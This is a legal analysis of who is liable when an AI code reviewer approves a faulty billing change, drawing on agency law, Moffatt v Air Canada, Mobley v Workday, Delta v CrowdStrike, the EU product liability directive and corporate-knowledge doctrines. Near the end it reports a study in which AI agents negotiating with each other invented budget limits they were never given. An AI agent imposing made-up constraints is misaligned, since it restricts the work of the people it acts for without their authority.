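American agency law also starts from the premise that an agent must be a person. The main reference is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, which courts often follow although it is not law. Its commentary to section 1.04 describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the legal consequences for the user are the same as if any other tool had malfunctioned. The commentary limits this view to the present, which leaves room for courts to revise it.

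Under the comparison with tools, a court may treat the AI reviewer's approval as the company's own act. That would establish only that the company approved the change, and the customer would still have to show that approving it was wrongful. Similarly, if a delivery van's brakes fail, the owner cannot shift the blame to the van, but an injured pedestrian usually still has to prove that somebody built or maintained it carelessly.

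Attribution to the user can have more direct effects in contract law. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted. It defines an *electronic agent* as a program or other automated means that acts or responds without review by an individual. Despite the name, the official commentary treats an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which under the commentary includes anything done by the person's electronic agent. Under section 14, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knows what they did.

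These rules cover the faulty invoices, which are electronic records in a transaction between the company and a customer. The company cannot disown them on the ground that its software issued them without human review. The Act probably does not bind the company to the AI reviewer's approval of the code merge, because that approval took place inside the company and the Act deals with records and signatures relating to transactions between two or more persons.

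Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The definition of AI would include an AI reviewer that can approve code, because it covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments".

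The section does not rule out other defences, and a defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity". If the billing company faced a negligence claim in California, it could not defend itself by saying that the AI reviewer had approved the change on its own. It could still argue that the supplier had concealed a known weakness, or that nobody could have foreseen this kind of failure. It probably could not ask a jury to assign part of the fault to the AI reviewer, because the reviewer is neither a person nor an entity in the usual legal sense.

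Parties may dispute whether a defence is barred or permitted, because "the AI acted by itself" and "nobody could have foreseen what the AI did" can describe the same event, and only the second is a permitted argument. The section also creates no new claim, so a customer must still prove negligence or some other wrong.

### A chatbot and a hiring tool

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the case people cite most often on whether a company can deny responsibility for its AI. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, who needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral, that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. It argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that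 the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission".

The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. It treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot's information was accurate. It did not hold the airline vicariously liable for the chatbot. The UK taskforce takes a similar approach. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the taskforce would look for carelessness in the design, testing and deployment of a chatbot, not in its output.

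*Moffatt* is a small-claims decision that does not bind other courts, and the sum was too small to attract much legal argument. It also applies more clearly to the invoices than to the code review. A customer who receives an invoice in the company's name can fairly treat it as the company's statement, as Moffatt did with the chatbot's answer, but no customer saw or relied on the AI reviewer's note that the change was low risk.

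*Mobley v. Workday*, a case pending in a federal court in California, concerns an AI tool that screens job applicants. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's software for screening, and he was rejected every time, often within minutes (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. The federal laws he relied on apply to employers, but they define an employer to include its agents.

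In July 2024 the court rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency but let the agent theory proceed, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024). The court found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to it their traditional function of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to the law firm Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). The alleged agent is Workday the company, not its algorithm, so the ruling is consistent with the Restatement's view that a program cannot be an agent.

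In May 2025 the court gave preliminary permission for a nationwide collective action on the age claim, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging liability for AI driven hiring tools*, and Chang cites a third amended complaint from March 2026. HR Dive reported that Workday has argued that the federal age-discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over practices that merely have a worse effect on older people. In 2024 the court decided only that the agent theory was plausible enough to proceed, not that Workday had discriminated against anyone.

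*Mobley* suggests that the supplier of an AI code reviewer may itself become a defendant if it takes over a decision from the company using the reviewer. But the argument in *Mobley* depended on statutes that extend an employer's duties to its agents. The overcharged customers would need to find a similar rule for billing, or show that the supplier owed them a duty of its own.

### Should the law treat AI as an employee?

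Some scholars would extend vicarious liability to algorithms. In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposed treating an algorithm as a company's employee for liability purposes if the company exercises substantial control over it and derives substantial benefits from it. The company would then answer for harm the algorithm caused as if a human employee had caused it. The algorithm would not need wages, rights or a bank account.

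One argument for treating an AI reviewer's act as the company's act is that otherwise a company can reduce its liability by automating review. Suppose two companies release the same faulty change and cause the same harm. At the first, a human reviewer carelessly missed a fault that a competent engineer would have caught, and the company is liable for that mistake however good its managers were. At the second, an AI reviewer missed the same fault, so the victim has to show that somebody was careless in building, choosing, configuring or supervising the system. If everyone involved took reasonable care, the victim may lose.

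Opponents reply that direct liability is enough. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) notes that many scholars doubt whether developers and deployers can be liable in tort for what AI agents do, and attributes that doubt to an assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive. According to a post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2024), courts have long balanced consumer safety against support for new industries, and there is no evidence they will fail to do so for AI. The UK taskforce also concluded that English law can generally deal with AI harms without a special liability regime.

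The proposal would also be difficult to apply, because vicarious liability requires a wrong and a court would have to decide when an AI reviewer had been "negligent". It could compare the system with a competent engineer or with other AI reviewers, and the two comparisons may give different answers for a system that catches many faults people miss but overlooks some that people would see. For a rented reviewer, the court would also have to decide who the "employer" is, since the supplier and the customer both have some control over the system and benefit from it.

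The reply is persuasive for people who have a contract with the company, because they can often recover without proving that anyone was careless. It is weaker for strangers, such as a pedestrian hit by a vehicle after a faulty software update. The taskforce itself, as quoted by Freshfields, says that in English law, if nobody was at fault and no strict liability applies, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", which means the victim bears the loss. Diamantis's proposal would change the result in some of those cases. Whether to make that change is a policy question that cannot be resolved from existing doctrine.

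### What the overcharged customers can claim

The customers in the billing example do not need to prove that the AI reviewer counts as an employee, or that a human was careless, to get their $300,000 back. Each paid more than the agreed price. If the company promised to charge that price, it broke its promise, regardless of who or what wrote and approved the code. Customers may also be able to claim *restitution*, the return of money paid by mistake, which generally requires no proof of fault. These rules are long established and apply directly to an unreviewed change. The review log matters mainly because it helps to identify the affected invoices.

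The right defendant is whichever company in the group made the contract. If a customer in England bought the subscription from an English subsidiary, the subsidiary owes the refund, even if its staff have never seen the code and its parent company ran the review process. If the customer wanted to sue over the review itself, the parent would be the more obvious defendant.

After paying, the company may try to recover the money from the suppliers of its AI tools. The taskforce expects contracts to settle most of these disputes. Where they do not, it considers the developer of a narrowly targeted application more likely to be liable than the developer of the underlying general-purpose model. Code reviewers would presumably count as narrowly targeted applications. The law firm A&O Shearman's *AI liability* highlights the Statement's suggestion that providing software updates could help establish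 that the application's developer owes a duty of care. This could matter to suppliers of AI reviewers, who update their products often.

Some customers will have lost more than the overcharge. A double payment might leave a small business unable to pay its staff on time. Damages for breach of contract can cover foreseeable losses of this kind, but software contracts often cap or exclude them. Even if the contract leaves room for a negligence claim, courts are reluctant to recognise a duty of care for purely financial loss, and the customer would also have to prove that releasing the change without human review was careless.

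## Whether releasing an unreviewed change is negligent or makes software defective

A customer who wants more than a refund, or an injured person who had no contract with the company, usually has to prove negligence. They must show that the company owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. European product liability law lets people claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless when software injures them or damages their belongings.

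### How a court would judge the decision to release

A court asks what the company knew or should have known when it released the change. American judges often start from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the resulting loss (L) and the burden of precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. The court decided that in a crowded wartime harbour the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours.

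For code review, P has to be the probability that a human reviewer would catch a serious fault that the AI reviewer missed. Suppose a review takes an hour of an engineer's time, which costs $100, and a serious billing fault costs $300,000. Human review is then worth its cost if it stops such a fault in more than one in 3,000 changes. For a help page where the worst mistake would cost $500, it would have to stop one in more than one in five changes. These figures are invented and courts rarely do this calculation, but they show why automatic approval can be reasonable for documentation and careless for billing.

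A court would weigh other precautions in the same way. The billing company could have written a test for customers who switch plans mid-month, released the change to 1% of customers first, or compared each night's invoices with the agreed prices. Any of these might have exposed the double charge, perhaps at a lower cost than regular human review.

Industry custom matters too, but it does not settle the question. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand still held the owner liable, because radios were cheap and useful and a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A software company therefore cannot escape liability just by showing that its competitors also let AI reviewers approve changes. Courts have traditionally let medical custom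 define reasonable care for doctors, but American courts have mostly declined to treat programming as a profession of that kind.

Breaching a company's own written policy is also only evidence of negligence. A company that requires human review of payment code and then skips it will struggle to explain why, but if every breach counted as negligence, companies would write weaker policies. In the billing example, the customers' best evidence is probably the settings page, which shows that the manager left the stricter options for billing files unused.

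### What Delta alleged against CrowdStrike

The leading American lawsuit about a careless software release concerns a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, and does not involve an AI reviewer. Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. On July 19, 2024, the update crashed more than eight million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at more than $500 million.

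According to Delta Air Lines' *Complaint* (2024), the certified version of Falcon defined 20 data fields and the update added a 21st. Falcon then tried to read memory it had no permission to access, and Windows crashed. Many of the computers crashed again on restarting, so staff had to repair them one at a time.

Delta alleged that CrowdStrike had not tested the update on even one computer, had sent it to everyone at once, and had no way to reverse it. It also alleged that CrowdStrike had avoided Microsoft's certification process by sending new content to a program that Microsoft had already certified. Delta had not enabled automatic updates, but the update still reached its computers.

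These allegations closely match the usual questions about negligence. To show that the harm was foreseeable, Delta pointed to a CrowdStrike update that had crashed Linux computers a few months earlier, and to a similar failure in 2010 at McAfee, where CrowdStrike's chief executive was then chief technology officer. The missing precaution would have taken little effort, since a trial on one machine would have revealed the fault. To show industry custom, Delta quoted the head of a competitor, SentinelOne, who called gradual release and the ability to reverse an update "table stakes". Delta also cited CrowdStrike's code of ethics ("we do not cut corners") and its own contract, which promised services "performed by qualified personnel in a thorough and workmanlike manner".

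CrowdStrike used a program called the Content Validator to check updates before release. In a preliminary review published within days of the outage, the company explained that a bug in the validator had let the faulty file through. CrowdStrike had trusted the validator and the success of earlier updates. The validator's role resembles that of an AI reviewer with the power to approve changes, and Delta's case indicates how a claimant might attack such an arrangement. Delta alleges breaches of contract over testing, staged release, reversal and certification, but not over a failure to have an engineer read the update.

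### What survived in Georgia

In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe of the Fulton County Superior Court let Delta's main claims against CrowdStrike proceed. Under Georgia law, a party is grossly negligent if it fails to take even the slight care that an inattentive person would take. The judge found Delta's allegations sufficient, in part because Delta had "specifically pled" that a test on one computer would have detected the error, as The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported. She also noted that CrowdStrike's president had publicly said the company did something "horribly wrong".

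Delta's computer trespass claim survived because Delta had declined automatic updates, so CrowdStrike's access might have been unauthorised. This argument would rarely help customers of a web service such as the billing company's, because the supplier changes code on its own machines.

News outlets disagree about whether the judge dismissed all of Delta's fraud claim against CrowdStrike. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reported that she dismissed the claim. According to ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage*, she dismissed only parts of it, and The Star reported that a narrower claim about an unauthorised "back door" survived. A partial dismissal fits better with the judge's words as CRN quoted them, since she rejected claims about statements made before the contract of June 30, 2022. Delta had already withdrawn its product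 liability claim, so the court did not decide whether the update was a defective product.

The ruling gives Delta limited support, since Delta still has to prove what it alleged. A Georgia judge can dismiss a claim at this stage only if it is certain to fail, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*.

The larger dispute may be over how much Delta can recover. The contract caps CrowdStrike's liability and excludes indirect losses. CrowdStrike also relies on the *economic loss rule*, which stops a party from recovering contract losses through a negligence claim. The judge did not accept Delta's general arguments against the rule, writing that two "successful, sophisticated business entities" could have agreed to avoid it. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects any damages to stay in the single-digit millions. Proving gross negligence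 could help Delta get past the contract's limits, since Georgia courts generally do not let a contract excuse gross negligence.

The two sides were still exchanging evidence when CrowdStrike reported on the quarter to April 2026. Passengers also sued CrowdStrike for negligence, but a federal court in Texas dismissed their case in June 2025 because the federal Airline Deregulation Act overrides such claims, according to Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* (2025). An appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026.

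CrowdStrike has not lost a case over the release, but its outage-related expenses total about $196 million after insurance, based on the annual figures in its *Commitments and Contingencies* and those for the following quarter.

### Whether reasonable care requires a human reviewer

No court appears to have held that reasonable care requires a person to read every software change. Custom gives a claimant some support, because human review has been normal in professional software development for decades. But the custom is weakening, at least at companies such as Vercel.

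A claimant also has to prove that a human reviewer would have caught the fault. Some faults are hard to see in the code, so the overcharged customers would probably need an expert to testify that a competent engineer would have noticed the double charge. If a competent engineer would probably have missed it too, the lack of human review did not cause the loss.

An AI reviewer that catches more faults than people do would strengthen the company's defence, but would not make it complete. Suppose the AI finds 90 of 100 faults and a person finds 70. If the person would also find 6 of the 10 that the AI misses, adding human review cuts the number of undetected faults from 10 to 4. A court would have to decide whether avoiding those six faults was worth the reviewer's time. If the person finds only faults that the AI has already found, human review does not make the software safer.

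An AI reviewer with a high overall detection rate can also be weak on one kind of code. It might find nearly every security hole but often miss errors in how a billing module divides a month's charges. The company's best defence would be a record of testing the reviewer on the company's own billing code after planting known faults in it, which would be much stronger evidence than a supplier's advertised average.

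Under the *T.J. Hooper* argument, a company that uses only human reviewers could eventually be negligent if an AI reviewer is cheap and finds serious faults that people miss. A sensible standard of care would therefore cover the whole release process, including tests, staged release and monitoring, and would require human review only where it adds enough to the other precautions.

A contract can require more than negligence law does. A customer could argue that a promise of work by "qualified personnel", like the one made to Delta, requires people to check each change. The supplier would reply that any people it uses must be qualified, but they need not perform every step. Courts have not yet settled this question for AI reviewers. CrowdStrike usually promises that its cloud services will perform consistently with "general industry standards". Under such a promise, industry custom may help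 define what the company owes its customers.

### Defective software in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if nobody was careless. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Older products remain under a 1985 directive, and lawyers disagreed about whether that directive covered software as a product.

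The new Directive expressly includes software, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. DataGuidance's *EU* explains that developers of software, including AI systems, count as manufacturers. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers the product as a whole, including its foreseeable use and its ability to learn after release. Software is not defective merely because no human reviewed it, but a manufacturer cannot excuse unsafe software by showing that a human reviewed it carefully.

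Suppose an AI reviewer approves a home thermostat update that no person has read. The update switches off the heating during a frost, and burst pipes flood the owner's flat. The owner has to prove that the product was defective, that the damage occurred and that the defect caused it. They do not have to find out who approved the update or show that automatic approval was unreasonable.

The manufacturer could not defend itself by showing that the thermostat was safe when it left the factory, because that defence does not apply to defects caused by software updates within the *manufacturer's control*. This term covers updates that the manufacturer supplies or authorises someone else to supply. A manufacturer that can supply updates may also be liable for failing to supply one needed for safety.

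If the owner bought the thermostat before the new rules began, an ordinary update would probably not bring it under the Directive. A *substantial modification* would, because the law treats the modified product as newly placed on the market. Broadly, a substantial modification is a change that was not foreseen in the original safety assessment and that either alters the product's original purpose or performance or creates or increases a hazard.

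Claimants sue under national law, so each member state has to write the Directive into its own law. The deadline is also December 9, 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. If a country misses it, the thermostat's owner generally cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private manufacturer, but national courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as that law's wording allows.

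Member states have little freedom to change the main rules, but they can decide whether to compensate non-material losses such as pain and suffering. Under certain conditions, they can also remove the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A multinational therefore needs to check the law of each country where it sells.

### Why the overcharged customers cannot use the Directive

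Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the Directive. They can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. The Directive does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes, or data used for professional purposes. If the burst pipes also flooded a shop downstairs, the shop's owner could not use the Directive to claim for ruined stock.

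The Directive does not create liability for the double charge in the billing example, whether the customer is a business or a private subscriber, because the loss is purely financial. Both still have claims in contract or for restitution. The Directive does not cover the $5 million missing from the ledger either, because it concerns a company's own business records.

If someone in the EU suffers damage that the Directive covers, the manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to that person. CrowdStrike's defence against Delta, by contrast, depends heavily on such limits. The injured person could also sue the manufacturer of a defective component. The supplier of an AI reviewer would probably not count as a component manufacturer, because its system helped to check the thermostat's software but never became part of it.

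### How missing records can hurt a defendant

Under the Directive, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. The manufacturer may have to present this evidence in a form the claimant can understand. For an AI-approved update, that could mean producing the review log, the test results, the reviewer's instructions and the approval settings.

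The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence, if an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. Once a defect is established, the court also presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.

The duty to disclose covers only evidence at the manufacturer's disposal, so never having kept a review log is different from refusing to hand one over. However, if technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that it is likely, and the court must then presume it. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, but without a log it may lack the evidence to do so.

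American courts can penalise a company for destroying relevant logs once it should have expected a lawsuit. A company that never created a log has not destroyed evidence, but it may struggle to persuade a jury that its review was careful. The UK taskforce similarly suggests that failing to record inputs could count against a developer.

A useful record would include the AI reviewer's version and instructions, the exact change it approved, the tests that ran and the name of the person who set the approval rule. The AI's written reasons are also worth keeping, although Jin and Chen found that such reasons may not explain the decision. Test results and evidence of how the company chose and monitored the reviewer would probably be more persuasive.

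### What the company could recover from its suppliers

After settling with its customers, the billing company might want the supplier of its AI reviewer to pay for its losses. These are the extra costs, such as tracing the fault, answering complaints, paying lawyers and correcting the accounts. The $300,000 it refunds is not a loss it can pass on, because it was never entitled to that money.

Suppose these costs come to $400,000 and the company paid $60,000 for the AI reviewer over the past year. Business software contracts commonly limit the supplier's liability to about a year's fees and exclude lost profits and other indirect losses. Under terms like these, the company would recover at most $60,000, or 15% of its costs, and perhaps less if some costs counted as indirect losses.

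To recover anything, the company would first have to show that the supplier broke a promise. Software suppliers typically promise that a service will work broadly as its documentation describes, as CrowdStrike does for its cloud services. If an AI reviewer misses one fault, the supplier has not necessarily broken that promise, especially if the documentation warns that the reviewer can make mistakes. If the contract also requires customers to check the output, the supplier will argue that the company should have done so. A claim would be stronger if the supplier had promised a particular detection rate or had concealed a known failure with billing code.

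A negligence claim in the United States would probably be challenged under the economic loss rule, as Delta's was. English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable liability limit in a supplier's standard terms, although this protection does not cover every international contract. An *indemnity*, a promise to cover someone else's losses, would not necessarily help either. CrowdStrike's customer contracts generally include one for claims that its products infringe intellectual property rights, which would not help a company facing complaints about its invoices.

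The supplier of the coding agent that wrote the fault could rely on similar limits. Before giving an AI reviewer control over billing, the company could try to negotiate a higher cap or a more specific promise, though a small customer may have little bargaining power. The company could also buy insurance. CrowdStrike expects its insurers to cover in full the settlements it has offered to some customers over the outage. The billing company's coverage would depend on its policy's wording, including any exclusion for AI systems or for faults in the company's own software.

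## Proving what a company knew or intended when no person looked

To get a refund or prove negligence, the overcharged customers do not have to show that anyone at the billing company knew about the double charge, but a prosecutor alleging fraud would. Fraud requires dishonesty or an intent to deceive, and many other offences and some civil claims also depend on what the defendant knew. When a change goes live without human review, there may be nobody with the necessary knowledge.

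The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, raised a similar problem in its 2025 discussion paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*. In its example, a company lets an AI system write to investors, and some of the statements are false. According to PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*, the Commission thought criminal liability would be difficult to establish because "no humans checked the outputs before they were sent" and so no employee knew the statements were false.

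### American law: adding up what employees knew

American federal courts attribute crimes to companies through *respondeat superior*, the principle that also makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs in civil cases. If an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company, the company is guilty too, even if the employee was junior or disobeying instructions. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* traces the rule to a 1909 railroad case, in which the Supreme Court held that companies may be "charged with the knowledge and purposes of their agents".

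The rule has a gap when several employees each know only part of the facts. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, addressed this gap in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough handed a teller several checks, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until 1985, after it received a grand jury subpoena.

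The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the total of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. Under this instruction, if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and two others knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The bank objected that this let the jury convict it for poor internal communication. The appeals court upheld the instruction. It reasoned that companies divide knowledge when they divide up work, and cannot plead innocence on the ground that no single employee had put the parts together.

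The jury convicted the bank but acquitted McDonough and the two head tellers, so a company can be guilty even if no individual is. But the case only weakly supports convicting a company in which nobody knew of the wrong. The offence also required willfulness, so the jury had to find either that an employee had willfully failed to file a report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duty. A former teller also testified that one head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report McDonough because he was "a good customer".

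Courts have used this *collective knowledge* theory only occasionally, according to Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026). In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to accept it as proof of knowledge under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money.

Even where a court accepts the theory, it gives a prosecutor little help in the billing example. The manager knew that the AI reviewer could approve changes to billing. The developer knew that the agent was rewriting the rules for customers who switch plans. A tester may have known that no test covered some of those customers. Together, they knew of a risk, but none of them knew about the double charge, so their combined knowledge does not include it. The result would be the same if the AI reviewer had written "may bill some customers twice" in its approval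 note and nobody had read it, because the theory combines what employees know and the AI reviewer is not an employee.

Once the engineer traces the double charge to the pull request, a court can treat the engineer's knowledge as the company's, so it would be dangerous for the company to keep sending the same invoices.

### English law: whose mind counts as the company's

English courts could traditionally convict a company of an offence that required a guilty mind only if someone senior enough to represent the company's "directing mind and will" had that guilty mind.

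*Tesco v Nattrass* (1971) shows how narrow this group was. A Tesco supermarket advertised washing powder at a reduced price, but an assistant restocked the shelf with full-price packets, and the store manager, who was supposed to check, did not notice. Tesco had a defence if it had taken proper care and the offence was another person's fault. The House of Lords accepted the defence because the manager, one of hundreds at Tesco, was not part of the company's directing mind and so counted as "another person".

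The Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, took a more flexible approach in *Meridian* (1995). An investment company's chief investment officer had bought a large stake in a listed New Zealand company without telling the board. The law required shareholders to disclose such stakes once they knew, or should have known, that they held them. Lord Hoffmann held that a court should ask whose knowledge the particular rule was meant to treat as the company's. In this case, it was that of the person with authority to buy the shares, because otherwise a board could avoid disclosure by paying little attention to its investment managers.

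Under an offence of knowingly releasing unsafe software, the person whose knowledge counts as the company's under *Meridian* might be whoever has authority to release it. If the company has given that authority to an AI reviewer, applying *Meridian* leads to the reviewer, which has no knowledge in the legal sense. A court might then consider what the person who delegated the authority knew, but that person may know nothing about the individual change.

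Parliament has since widened the group of people whose crimes count as the company's. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made a company guilty of certain economic crimes if a senior manager committed them while acting within the scope of their authority. This change took effect on December 26, 2023, according to HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability*. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended the rule to all offences from June 29, 2026, as Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) explains.

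People count as senior managers, whatever their job title, if they play a significant role in deciding how the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities are run, or if they actually manage those activities (Withers, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*). A chief technology officer would probably qualify, but an engineering manager who runs one team probably would not. The prosecution does not have to show that the company authorised the crime or knew about it, and *Section 250* (Hargreaves, 2026) notes that good compliance procedures are no defence.

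But the new rule often makes no difference when no person reviewed the change, because the senior manager must still have committed the offence, including its mental element. If nobody at any level knew about the double charge, counting more people's knowledge does not help the prosecution.

### The programmer's state of mind

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal found another way to decide what a company knew when software acted for it. Both sides of the trade had used automated programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and a mistake by its staff cut off the exchange's outside price data. B2C2's trading program then sold about 309 units of the cryptocurrency ether for 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

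Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake and that B2C2 knew or should have known it. No one at B2C2 knew of the trades as they happened, so the majority looked at the state of mind of Maxime Boonen, the director who had written almost all of B2C2's program. Boonen had included a fallback price of ten bitcoin per ether so that the program would always have a price and B2C2 would be protected against unexpected events. The court accepted that he had not set this price to exploit other people's mistakes, and B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

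The majority asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that. It did not require a programmer to foresee the exact error. It also considered what he learned between writing the program and the trades. A person who discovers the problem and leaves the program running to profit from it cannot rely on having been innocent when they wrote the code.

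The approach depended on the program being *deterministic*, by which the court meant that it always gives the same output for the same input and does only what its programmer specified. Traditional programs usually have both properties. An AI reviewer can have the first without the second, because a supplier can make a model give the same answer every time without anybody having decided what that answer should be. The court looked at Boonen because he had chosen the price, and nobody chose the AI reviewer's approval of the billing change in that sense.

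Several people could count as the programmer. The supplier's engineers trained the AI reviewer but had never heard of the billing module. Whoever wrote the company's review instructions knew what the reviewer should look for. The manager knew which files it could approve, and the developer knew the purpose of the change. A court could ask whether any of them expected the reviewer to miss faults of this type and intended the company to profit from them. A manager who told the AI reviewer to ignore billing errors in the company's favour would meet that test, but nobody in the example would. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further for computers that could be said to have minds of their own.

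Lord Mance, who dissented, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He found the answer obvious, because Boonen had e-mailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". This test is easier to apply to an AI reviewer, because it does not depend on who specified the output. Anyone in the billing department who saw an invoice charging a customer twice for the same days would recognise a mistake. But Lord Mance was deciding whether to undo a transaction. What someone would have known is a reasonable basis for that decision, but a poor one for convicting them of fraud.

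### Choosing not to look

Prosecutors who cannot prove knowledge may be able to prove *wilful blindness*, which American courts treat as equivalent. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that a wilfully blind defendant must have believed that a fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A manager who lets an AI reviewer approve changes to save time does neither. The manager might be wilfully blind, however, if they had seen signs of double charging and told colleagues to stay out of the billing files so that nobody could say they knew.

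*Recklessness* is easier to prove. The Model Penal Code, a model statute that has influenced the law in many American states, defines it as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that courts should apply this test to the decision to deploy an AI system. The paper reports experiments in which AI agents negotiating with each other invented budget limits without being told to. As such evidence accumulates, it argues, companies will find it harder to claim they were unaware of the risks.

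This is convincing for high-risk uses where the company has seen evidence of a specific danger. General knowledge that AI reviewers miss faults is much weaker evidence, since human reviewers miss them too. The case against the billing manager would be stronger if he or she had left the AI reviewer in charge after tests showed that it missed a third of the planted billing faults. Gervais and Nay also suggest that courts may infer awareness from a failure to stress-test a system in a high-risk setting. But under *Global-Tech*, a company that merely fails to investigate is not wilfully blind.

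Recklessness is enough for some civil claims. In England, a customer who relied on a false invoice might sue for *deceit*, the civil wrong of making a false statement without believing it to be true. According to Slaughter and May, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce suggested that a person would be liable for an AI-generated statement if they knew enough about what the AI would say and intended others to act on it, or if they were reckless as to its truth. The customer would therefore try to show that the billing company did not care whether its invoices were correct. Skipping human review would be relevant evidence but probably not enough, because the company ran tests and an AI review.

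### Offences that need no guilty mind in the company

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 also created an offence of failing to prevent fraud, in force since September 2025. It applies to large organisations, broadly those with at least two of the following: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. The organisation is guilty if an *associated person* commits a fraud intending to benefit the organisation or its clients, even if no senior manager knew. It has a defence if it had *reasonable procedures* to prevent fraud, or if it was reasonable to have none.

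Employees, agents and subsidiaries are associated persons, and so is anyone else who performs services for or on behalf of the organisation. An AI reviewer performs a service in the everyday sense, but it is not a person and cannot commit the underlying fraud. Its supplier is a person but would usually provide a service *to* the company, which the government's guidance distinguishes from acting on its behalf. The offence therefore does not require a guilty mind at the top of the company, but someone must still have acted dishonestly.

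The table applies the rules to four versions of the billing example. It assumes the company is large enough and that the fraud has the necessary connection to the country concerned.

| What happened | Guilty under *respondeat superior*? | Guilty under the English senior-manager rule? | Guilty of failing to prevent fraud? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No employee noticed the fault | No | No | No |
| The AI reviewer's note described the fault, but nobody read it | Only if an employee was wilfully blind | Only if a senior manager acted dishonestly | Only if an associated person acted dishonestly |
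| A developer hid the double charge in the code to increase revenue | Yes | No, unless a senior manager took part | Yes, unless the company had reasonable procedures |
| The chief technology officer found the fault and dishonestly let the invoices continue | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the company had reasonable procedures |

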